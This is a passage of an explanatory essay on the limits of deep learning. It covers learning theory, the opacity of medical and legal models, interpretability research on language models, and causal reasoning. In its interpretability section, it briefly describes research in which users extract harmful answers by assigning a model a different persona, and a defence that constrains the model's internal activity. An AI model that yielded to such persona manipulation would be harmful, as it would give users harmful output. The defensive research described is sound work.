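Linear regression is simple enough to show why. Suppose that a model with p weights learns from n examples, that the inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and that the answers contain noise with variance σ². The extra error that this noise causes on new data averages

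σ²p / (n − p − 1) when the model has clearly fewer weights than examples, and

σ²n / (p − n − 1) when it has clearly more.

With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, this gives:

| Weights | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

A model with exactly 100 weights can fit 100 examples in only one way, and it often needs huge weights to reproduce the noise. A model with 1,000 weights can fit them in infinitely many ways, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, so the memorized noise has little effect on new predictions.

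But noise causes only part of the error. In this example, a model with far too many weights also underestimates the real pattern, and this error grows with the model's size. Whether a larger model does better overall depends on the data, so Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among the field's open problems. Nobody has found a general definition of the "simple" functions that networks seem to tend to learn.

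Theorists have also learned a lot by studying imaginary networks with infinitely wide layers. Such a network trains in one of two ways, depending on how strongly the designer scales down its output. In the "lazy" regime, its weights barely move and it never develops new internal features, as in the straight-line approximation. In the "rich" regime, the weights have to change more, and the network develops features. Simon and colleagues show that a single number, set before training, also determines whether a finite network learns features. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three units used.

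Another result bears on LeCun's point about missing guarantees. If the loss along some direction is λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature, one step of gradient descent with step size η turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ. When λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training should diverge. In experiments that used the whole dataset at every step, the curvature rose to about 2/η and then stayed there. Theorists can now explain that it stays there because the overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but they still can't explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

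Scaling laws have had less success as explanations. Kepler accurately described the planets' orbits decades before Newton explained them. Newton's theory also let astronomers calculate orbits Kepler had never seen, and work out when another planet's pull would disturb the pattern. Researchers who use a scaling law are still in Kepler's position. They can extend the curve, but they have to measure its exponent again for each new kind of data or network, and they can't calculate where it will bend.

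One of many candidate explanations, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, treats the data as lying on a surface with d dimensions and predicts an exponent of about 4/d. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan's team measured for language models would then imply about 53 dimensions. To test this properly, researchers would have to measure d without using the scaling curve and then use d to predict the exponent correctly. Simon and colleagues call that kind of prediction the decisive test, and write that no theory yet passes it reliably across realistic settings. The architecture and training algorithm may also affect the exponent.

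### A wrong explanation that did little harm

None of this shows that better explanations would have produced better networks. Batch normalization suggests that they sometimes don't matter much. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced this technique in 2015. For each unit in a layer, it takes the values that the unit computes across a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

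normalized value = (value − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

The network then applies a scale and a shift that it learns during training. Ioffe and Szegedy reported that an image classifier with normalization matched its earlier accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Their explanation was that changes in earlier layers normally keep changing a layer's inputs, so the layer has to keep adapting, and that normalization keeps those inputs more stable.

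The technique spread widely, and Rahimi used it in his talk as an example of something nobody understood. He had meant to add, "But it works amazingly well in practice", but forgot the line on stage.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested the explanation by training one network without batch normalization, one with it, and one with random noise added after each normalization. The noise changed at every step, so the layers of the noisy network had less stable inputs than those of the network without normalization. The noisy network still trained about as well as the one with ordinary normalization, and better than the one without it. The researchers concluded that stable inputs did not explain the benefit, and proposed that normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights move, so that larger steps are safe.

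This was the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi and Recht had wanted. It improved the explanation, but engineers had already been benefiting from the technique for three years. An incorrect explanation therefore doesn't necessarily delay a technique's use. We can't tell whether a correct one would have led somebody to an even better technique in 2015.

### A theory that saved money

The theory of wide networks gives the opposite result. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. They can try dozens of values on a small model, but a single run of a large one may cost millions of dollars. The best learning rate for a narrow network is usually too high for a wide one.

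The reason lies in how sums grow. A unit with n inputs adds up n products of weights and values. At the start, the weights are random and the products partly cancel, so the sum grows only with √n. Starting weights of a typical size of 1/√n therefore keep it steady. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, however, and those changes add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, every weight moves by roughly η at each step, so

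change in the sum ≈ n × η

The learning rate η has to shrink in proportion to 1/n for the sum to change by the same amount at every width n. A hidden layer that is 32 times as wide therefore needs a learning rate 1/32 as large. Weights at the input and output follow different rules. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists worked out all of these rules by asking which ones would keep training stable at infinite width while still letting features develop. Under these rules, the best base learning rate stays almost the same as the network grows.

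Greg Yang and colleagues applied this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 version of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. In a smaller test, they transferred settings from a model with 13 million parameters to one with 350 million, and the tuning took as much compute as training the larger model once.

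Engineers might have found similar rules by training networks of several widths and fitting a trend. The theory also concerns infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully account for how well the transfer works at the widths people use. Still, the lack of an explanation had made development expensive, and the theory reduced that cost. It did not give networks any ability that more spending could not have given them.

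### Testing in place of understanding

Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a reason such cases have been rare. Improving an AI method used to require somebody who understood it well enough to design a better algorithm. Once developers could improve networks fairly predictably by adding data and computing power, they had less need for explanations. They could also change something, measure the effect on a benchmark and keep whatever raised the score. Doctors can't work this way, for practical and ethical reasons.

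He finds a similar pattern in the history of AI. People could trace each step of a symbolic program, but the programs broke down outside carefully restricted settings. The statistical methods that followed had mathematical guarantees, but making them larger did not reliably make them better. Deep learning offered less understanding than either and eventually outperformed both. Data and computing power were also growing throughout this period, so the pattern doesn't mean that understanding is a handicap.

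Established engineering fields also test their products, but their theories tell them in advance a good deal about how the products will behave. Nguyen argues that in AI, testing replaces that prior understanding. How well it can do so depends on what the tests have to establish. Suppose that the tumour network makes no mistakes on n independent scans. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

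p ≈ 3/n

If a model reads 3,000 test scans without a mistake, a hospital can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below one in 1,000. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, it would need 3 million scans without a mistake. The calculation holds only for scans from the same source as the test scans, so it guarantees nothing for a second hospital with a different scanner.

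Developers would like to know beforehand which inputs will cause trouble, but Nguyen writes that there is no generally reliable way to tell when an input lies outside what the training data covered. Adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a network, make the problem worse because the attacker looks for cases that the tests missed. Cryptographers face a similar difficulty, since a cipher that has survived every attack so far may still fall to the next one. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a comment on the dispute between Rahimi and LeCun, likens early cryptography to alchemy, before Claude Shannon and later Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave the field its modern foundations.

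Nguyen thinks developers may get a long way towards general intelligence by testing and scaling alone. He thinks understanding matters much more for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. For alignment, developers need to know what a system will do in conditions they have not tested, including whether it will do things it must never do.

### Which limits a theory could remove

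Nguyen cites work by Simon and colleagues as a sign that a scientific theory may be in its early stages. They call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe motion. They point to solvable cases, infinite limits, empirical laws, rules for hyperparameters, and similarities between networks with different designs. For example, two types of image generator produced nearly identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. If the design makes so little difference, a fairly simple explanation may cover many networks. However, how similar two networks look inside depends partly on how researchers compare them.

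They note that deep learning's practical success is recent and that experiments on networks are quick and cheap, in answer to the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They tell those who think language models are too complicated that theories of single components can be useful long before anyone can explain a whole model, and Yang's results support this. But they concede that theory still plays little role in everyday practice, and their paper's title is a forecast. Most of the practical benefits they can cite concern how to set up and run training.

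The lack of a theory most clearly makes development more expensive, because engineers search by trial and error for settings that they might otherwise calculate. Companies also have to guess how much they will gain from a much larger training run. A theory could improve such decisions without increasing the gains from larger runs, and it might even show that those gains will soon run out.

The lack of a theory is a less convincing explanation for missing abilities. Researchers understood exactly why Marcus's 1997 networks and the perceptron failed, but the remedy was still a different network or different data. A theory may help researchers find such a remedy, but engineers have often found one without a theory.

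The most serious limit that the lack of a theory plausibly produces is that developers can't know in advance when a network will fail, which is partly why they need so many tests. The theory that Simon and colleagues expect may remove only part of this limit, because it focuses more on predicting average behaviour accurately than on guarantees about the worst case. It might eventually predict the tumour network's error rate at a new hospital, but not which scans the network will get wrong.

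## Whether the opacity of trained networks limits them or only their use

A doctor who uses the tumour network gets no explanation of its outputs, a problem that *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls inference opacity. Marcus left open how much this opacity matters in the long run.

Opacity can't limit a network directly, because the network gives the same answers whether or not anyone understands how it works. Any harm must come through people, who may refuse to use an accurate network, trust a bad one, or fail to find a fault they could have fixed.

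### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should make such decisions with models they can read. She calls it a myth that these models are necessarily less accurate. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups:

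- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anybody with more than three earlier offences

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for Broward County in under a minute. A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, about 73% of the forms will contain an error.

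COMPAS is weaker evidence about deep learning than it looks. Rudin points out that no standard machine learning algorithm produced it, and that people could probably understand it if the company published it, so the problem is secrecy rather than complexity. Her claim about accuracy is also strongest for tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests, whereas deep learning made its largest gains on data like the pixels in a scan.

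Rudin thinks that developers can make even vision networks partly readable without losing accuracy. Her group at Duke University later built a network that compares parts of a mammogram with stored examples, such as a mass with a spiky edge. Using 1,136 images from 484 patients, the group found it as accurate as an opaque network. A radiologist can compare an edge in the mammogram with the stored one and disagree that they are alike, but nobody can follow how the network measures the likeness.

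She is equally critical of the usual alternative of keeping the opaque model and building a second one to explain it. If the second model agreed with the first every time, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90% of the time, users can't tell which explanations belong to the other 10%. Even close agreement can mislead. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

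For images, the most common explanation is a saliency map, which colours each pixel according to how much a small change in it would alter the output:

saliency of pixel i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

where f is the network's score and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel. Rudin shows two such maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some widely used methods failed an even simpler test, because their maps hardly changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights.

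Rudin's best evidence that opacity can hold back performance comes from New York's electrical grid, where she helped predict failures from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, no algorithm beat another by more than 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. An opaque model might have matched the readable ones at first and fallen behind later, because nobody would have known what to correct.

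In Rudin's view, a hospital that uses an opaque model has often given up readability without gaining accuracy. Caruana also prefers readable models, but in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models* he accepts that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to understand. He argues that this limits how accurate a model hospitals can safely use, so a hospital may have to choose between a model it can trust and one that is right more often.

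Neither view requires every model to be readable. A researcher interviewed by AIhub thinks black boxes are generally fine for advertising or labelling pictures of dogs, where mistakes do little harm, and for work that a person can check afterwards. That covers much of what language models do, including writing code that somebody tests.

### The surgeon who can't explain

In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton asked people on Twitter to imagine that they had cancer and a choice of two surgeons. An AI surgeon that couldn't explain how it worked cured 90% of its patients, and a human surgeon cured 80%. He asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. An audience at the 2018 NeurIPS conference had faced a similar choice, between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing the patient and a robot whose workings were unexplained but which had a 2% chance. All but one of those who voted chose the robot.

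Hinton has pointed out that people can't always explain themselves either. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports his example of people reading a handwritten number without being able to say how they did it.

*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes the surgeon question and a reply from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who asked about the 10% whom the AI fails to cure. The AI might have been trained mostly on data from white men and do consistently worse for everybody else. Suppose it cures 97.5% of one group, which makes up four fifths of the patients, and 60% of the rest. The average is still 90%, but patients in the smaller group would be much better off with the human surgeon if he cures 80% of both groups.

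This is a serious objection to relying on an average, but a hospital could discover the difference by counting cures in each group, without understanding how the AI works. Opacity makes things worse when nobody thought to count a group's cures separately.

Rudin objected that the 2018 audience should have had a third option, a robot that was as good as the first and could also explain itself. Her team had come to the conference for a contest in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. The team found less than 1% difference in accuracy between deep networks and simple methods, so it broke the rules and entered a readable model. This was a good solution for loans, but nobody has shown that it would work for surgery.

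Hinton's question also assumes that the 90% applies to a hospital's own patients, which is what the hospital would find hardest to establish. If it does apply, the argument for the AI is very strong. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes a parallel from Alex London, who notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still aren't certain why lithium stabilizes mood. The paper argues in response that medicine also involves relations between people, and that an opaque system deprives patients of answers about their own treatment. That may be right, but some patients would accept that loss for a better chance of a cure.

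### Asthma and the 2017 debate

The comparison with drugs had already come up at NeurIPS in December 2017, in a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability. Rich Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that it does, against LeCun and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell University. The symposium that hosted the debate, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, had used the example of self-driving cars to argue for interpretability, since their developers need to understand rare but serious mistakes.

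LeCun argued that testing is what matters in the end. Drug companies test a new drug in stages, starting with animals, and stop a trial if too many patients die. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anybody explained how it worked. Caruana answered that tests miss some faults that people can find only if they can read the model, and he gave pneumonia as his example.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. They compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. A neural network scored 0.86, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77. But a model made of readable rules had learned from the same records that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

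The doctors knew that asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often because hospitals treated them as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose that 20% of these patients would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, and that 11% of patients without asthma die. A model would then be correct to predict that asthma lowers the risk for patients who receive the usual care, but sending an asthmatic patient home because of that prediction would raise their risk of death from 5% to 20%.

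Testing on held-out records would not have exposed the fault, because the patients in those records had received the same intensive care. Learning the pattern would have raised the network's score. A trial in which doctors followed its advice would have revealed the problem, but only after some patients had died. LeCun's comparison therefore works only for systems that go through trials like those for drugs, and a good score on old data cannot replace such a trial.

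This fault came from using records of treated patients to decide who could do without treatment. Opacity made it harder to see but did not cause it, since the readable rules contained the same mistake. The researchers suspected that the network had learned it too. They could have corrected for asthma, but because the network was opaque, they had no way of knowing what else was wrong with it. They therefore made the sensible decision to prefer logistic regression for use with patients, even though the network was more accurate.

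Caruana and several colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a model of the form

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for pairs of factors

Each f is a curve or a short table that a doctor can look at and edit. The model's AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than random forests, an opaque method that averages many decision trees. This result fits Rudin's view of accuracy better than Caruana's own. The curves showed the asthma mistake again. Heart disease and chest pain also seemed to protect patients, presumably for similar reasons. A doctor could remove the false benefit of asthma by editing its term. Setting the term to the correct value would take medical judgement or data on untreated patients, and no explanation of the model can supply either.

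### Radiologists after the forecast

Radiology is a good test of how far opacity limits use, because networks are good at reading images and hospitals have had years to adopt them. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, since it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Six years later, Marcus wrote in Nautilus that not one radiologist had been replaced.

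Demand for radiologists has grown since 2016. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress in September 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average. By then, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only the analysis of images and had been wrong about the timing.

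Many people in medicine blame opacity for the slow adoption of AI. *Artificial intelligence algorithms in orthopaedics* cites a guide that calls black-box models a major barrier to safe clinical use, and *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* lists doctors' lack of trust among the largest concerns. Babic, Gerke and colleagues put more weight on users' behavior, arguing that a device's benefit depends largely on the people using it, who have their own biases and sometimes an aversion to algorithms.

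A less accurate model can be the better choice if people act on its output more often. If an opaque network finds 95% of tumours but doctors act on only 80% of its correct warnings, they will treat 76% of the tumours. If a readable network finds only 90% but doctors act on 95% of its correct warnings, they will treat about 86%. In a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, a network was more accurate than most of the participating radiologists, but radiologists who saw its predictions did no better on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight. The experiment didn't test whether explanations would have helped.

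Several of the other obstacles would remain even if every network were transparent. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, teaching, and talking to patients and other doctors. Some American malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. Explanations might reassure insurers, but somebody would still have to be liable.

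Networks also transfer badly between hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.93 on new images from those systems and 0.82 on images from a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the first two systems showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so recognizing the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. Rudin cites Zech's observation that the network picked up on the word "portable", which described the X-ray machine, and says that an interpretable model, or even an after-the-fact explanation, would have revealed the problem. Zech's team did notice it, with the help of heat maps similar to those she criticizes, so an imperfect explanation can be enough to raise suspicion about a network even if it can't justify trusting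 it.

The best evidence that opaque networks can still be put to use comes from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms either read by two radiologists, as usual, or scored first by a network. In the network group, two radiologists then read the highest-scoring images, and one read the rest. Results from 2025 showed 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the network and 5.0 without it, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Results from early 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appearing between screenings with the network and 1.76 without it, so the reduction in readings hadn't led to more missed tumours.

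The trial supports LeCun's argument about testing, because the researchers tested the whole procedure on real patients and nobody had to understand the network's weights. But the radiologists stayed, so the trial supports Hinton's view of accuracy more than his forecast about jobs.

### Learning about the world from an opaque network

Scientists want to learn from networks as well as get correct answers from them. A network that predicts disease well might be using information that doctors don't have, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can learn it without understanding how the network works.

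Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that scientists can use a network to understand a phenomenon without understanding the network itself better. She imagines a climate model that has to compute factorials (n! = 1 × 2 × … × n). Scientists needn't know which of several possible routines does the multiplication, as long as it is correct. Uncertainty about how the model relates to the real climate is what limits their understanding of the climate. Similarly, a network that detects skin cancer could lead doctors to a new visual pattern, which they could then investigate. Sullivan thinks researchers already know enough about how such networks are trained and tested, and about which parts of an image affect their output.

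Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that networks are very unlike factorials. Anybody can write down the rule for a factorial in one line. Nobody can do this for recognizing handwritten digits, even in tiny pictures of 28 by 28 pixels that are either black or white. There are

2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10²³⁶

such pictures, and the usual dataset labels 70,000 of them. Scientists know neither the correct function in full nor the one that the network has learned. Saliency maps don't help much, because each describes only how the output changes close to one picture. Räz and Beisbart allow that a network can give scientists a weak sort of understanding, but deny that it tells them why something happens.

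In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, Beisbart (2025) looks for a compromise. He argues that a network can give people explanatory understanding only if it contains an explanation, and that scientists typically don't know whether it does. They can still use the network to infer information that helps explain something, as part of a larger investigation.

The pneumonia records fit this compromise. A readable model showed that asthmatic patients survived more often, which was true and worth knowing, and doctors supplied the reason. If the pattern had existed only in the network's weights, nobody would have thought to explain it. Opacity therefore restricts science more directly than it restricts diagnosis, since a diagnosis can help a patient who never learns the reason for it.

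### What researchers have found inside language models

Rudin would rather replace opaque models than explain them. Language models have no interpretable replacement of similar ability, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand the existing networks. They can rarely learn much from a single unit, because it often responds to several unrelated things.

In March 2025 Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a detailed attempt on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained a second network to reproduce the calculations in the model's layers using a dictionary of 30 million "features", of which only a few should be active at a time. Roughly speaking, training minimized

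reconstruction error + λ × amount of feature activity

CORELS has a similar penalty on complexity, but it simplifies the model that makes the decision, whereas Anthropic's simplifies only the description of a model.

Many of the features corresponded to something recognizable, such as Texas. The researchers drew a graph of which features had strengthened which others as the model produced an answer, then checked the graph by changing features inside the original model. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

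Another prompt described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Before it answered, features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never mentioned, were active. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested a symptom that fits another diagnosis. A doctor could agree or disagree with this explanation of the output.

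Such explanations are still hard to get. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. Even in those cases, it captured only part of the calculation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. The substitute network also chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies here, though experiments on the original model partly answer it. Changing the "Texas" features to "California" made the model answer Sacramento, so those features had something to do with the answer.

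Some researchers have since lowered their ambitions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now preferred partial methods whose usefulness it could measure on practical problems. Work by Christina Lu and colleagues, published in January 2026, shows that a partial method can be useful without an understanding of the whole model. They found a direction in the internal activity of three openly available models that tracks how closely a model keeps to its role as a helpful assistant. Preventing the activity from drifting too far along that direction roughly halved the harmful answers that users could get by giving the model a different persona, with little effect on its abilities.

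Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried instead to make language models readable from the start. In November 2025 they described small models trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit had few connections. They could trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it. But the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. Rudin's claim that readability often requires no sacrifice is therefore badly wrong for language at present, though it is well supported for data such as arrest and loan records.

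### Decisions that require reasons

Dario Amodei argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that opacity already keeps AI out of some kinds of work. In finance and safety-critical systems, a few mistakes can do great harm, and companies can't set firm limits on what a model will do. In other cases the law is the obstacle, as with mortgages, where lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

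Amodei runs a company that would profit from wider use of AI, but he isn't exaggerating how hard it is to sell a model whose failures nobody can predict. His first argument is partly about reliability, however. If a bank could see how its model worked and found that it made rare, expensive mistakes, the bank still wouldn't want to use it. Understanding the model would help only if someone could then correct the mistakes or recognize the cases where they occur.

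European law already gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. Rudin complained in 2018 that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, didn't make clear whether the explanation had to be accurate. The EU's Court of Justice partly settled this in February 2025, in a case where an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex mathematical formula would not be enough. A printout of a network's multiplications would presumably be inadequate for the same reason.

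Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect somebody in areas such as hiring, credit, education and public benefits. It would usually not cover a patient whose scan the tumour network had flagged, because the Act lists most diagnostic software separately, as a medical device. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in these areas to 2 December 2027. Those rules also determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right will probably have little effect before then.

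Neither law clearly forbids opaque networks. The court suggested that a company might satisfy the privacy law by telling a customer how different data would have changed the result. A bank could work this out by rerunning its network with different amounts of debt until the result changed, without understanding the network's weights. It could tell an applicant that she would have got the loan if she had owed $1,000 less. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for serious decisions, since the smallest change that reverses the result may differ from person to person, and the applicant still can't see what the model left out.

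She proposes a stricter rule that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well. She also suggests a milder rule that would only require companies selling a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Companies would then have to try building a readable model, and their customers could see how much accuracy, if any, the black box added.

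## Whether networks predict without forming explanations of their own

Besides being opaque to people, a network may lack an explanatory model of its own. If so, it should fail on some new cases, and more data of the same kind can't fix that. Marcus listed causation among the limits of deep learning, but the computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out the argument in detail.

### One table, two causal accounts

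Suppose that a survey asks 100 people whether they take a daily walk and whether they sleep well.

| | Sleep well | Sleep badly |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 40 | 10 |
| Don't walk | 20 | 30 |

Perhaps walking improves sleep. Half of the people walk, and as a result 80% of them sleep well, compared with 40% of the others. Or perhaps good sleep gives people the energy to walk. In that case 60% sleep well to begin with, and two thirds of the good sleepers go for walks, but only a quarter of the bad sleepers do. Both accounts reproduce the table exactly. For example, the share of people who walk and sleep well is

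0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on the first account, and 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 on the second.

Now suppose a campaign gets everybody to walk. If walking improves sleep, 80 of the 100 will sleep well. If sleep causes walking, the number will stay at 60. Pearl writes P(sleep | walk) for the share of good sleepers among people who happen to walk, and P(sleep | do(walk)) for the share if something from outside makes everybody walk. The first is 0.8 on either account, but the second is 0.8 if walking improves sleep and 0.6 if sleep causes walking.

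Pearl calls these two levels association and intervention. His third level, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in a case that has already turned out one way. Ann walked and slept well. Would she have slept well without the walk? Even a perfect experiment can leave this open. Imagine that researchers decide by coin toss who walks, and again find that 80% of the walkers and 40% of the others sleep well. Two very different populations would give that result:

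| Type of person | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps well either way | 40% | 20% |
| Sleeps well only after a walk | 40% | 60% |
| Sleeps well only without a walk | 0% | 20% |
| Never sleeps well | 20% | 0% |

In population A, half of the walkers who slept well would have done so anyway. In population B, only a quarter would.

A network trained on the survey to predict sleep from walking would learn the values 0.8 and 0.4. Its loss would be the same whichever account was true, and a million more rows wouldn't change that. Pearl told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that "all the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". The survey does impose a wall in the strict sense on the question of which account is true, but the wall comes from the data, since a statistician or a symbolic program with only this table couldn't answer it either.

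### Fitting functions and building models

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues described a similar gap between recognizing patterns and building models that explain what one sees. One example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo while jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind network trained for about 924 hours of game time scored less than a tenth as much as a person who had practised for two hours. A person who knows the game can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as losing as quickly as possible or beating a friend by a few points. The network had learned only which actions raised the score, so it would have needed retraining for a new goal.

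Later programs learned faster, partly by doing what Lake's team recommended. EfficientZero, from 2021, learned to predict the effects of its moves in a game and used the predictions to plan. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median result was slightly above human level, but its Frostbite result was still far below that. Its model of each game was a neural network that had learned from play, so neural networks can fall on either side of Lake's contrast between patterns and models.

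Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at UCLA, made the distinction in 2018 by describing a network as computing a function from inputs to outputs. The network could learn from records of fires and alarms that an alarm usually follows a fire, but not whether the alarm reacts to heat or smoke. Someone with a model of a smoke alarm can predict that a guest with a cigar will set it off, without having seen this happen. To make the same prediction, the function would need smoke among its inputs and examples that include smokers.

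Darwiche accepted that functions could do a lot. He thought the real surprise of deep learning was how many abilities require only a function small enough for a computer to store and learn, and that nobody knew how many others would too. Chess offers a partial answer. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters that played fast chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. But it learned from positions that a conventional chess program had evaluated by searching, so its training answers came from a system with an exact model of the game.

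Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull applied the argument to language models in The New York Times in March 2023. In their example, someone holding an apple predicts that it will fall if she opens her hand. To explain the fall, she would have to add that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. They thought ChatGPT could only describe and predict. They also claimed that such systems learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal ease, and so can't explain why human languages have the structure they do.

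In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested Chomsky's premise that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as possible ones. They trained small models on English and on distorted versions of it, some with shuffled words and some with grammatical markers placed by counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, so the premise looks doubtful, but the experiment didn't test whether a model can explain why an apple falls.

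### Learning causes from experiments and from text

The survey would have been enough if a coin toss had decided who walked. Sleep could not have caused the walking, and ordinary curve fitting would correctly predict what happens when everybody walks. Defenders of deep learning therefore reply that networks can learn causes from data that record interventions. A program that learns a game by playing it collects such data constantly, because each of its moves is an intervention.

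A network may not need to act during training. In 2023, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained networks to imitate an expert that ran experiments and then used the results to reach a goal. In new situations, the networks also experimented first, then used causal links that had never appeared in their training data.

Networks can also get causal information from text. A report that doctors had half of their patients walk in a trial and found no difference in sleep would answer the causal question that the survey couldn't. Language models train on huge numbers of such reports. In 2023, Emre Kıçıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which affects the other. It was right about 97% of the time, well ahead of methods that work only from measurements, but they also found that it had memorized part of the test set. A model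 that repeats causal accounts from its training text can be very useful to a doctor even if it can't work out a cause that nobody has written about.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also at Google DeepMind, proved in 2024 that if a system's decisions stay close to optimal under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate causal model of those surroundings. The result supports the critics, because a system without such a model will do badly after some change, but it also supports the defenders, because developers who trained a network to cope with enough changes would get a causal model without building one in. The theorem doesn't show how much change ordinary training covers. Researchers have tried to find out by training networks on small artificial worlds whose rules they know completely.

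### Orbits without gravity

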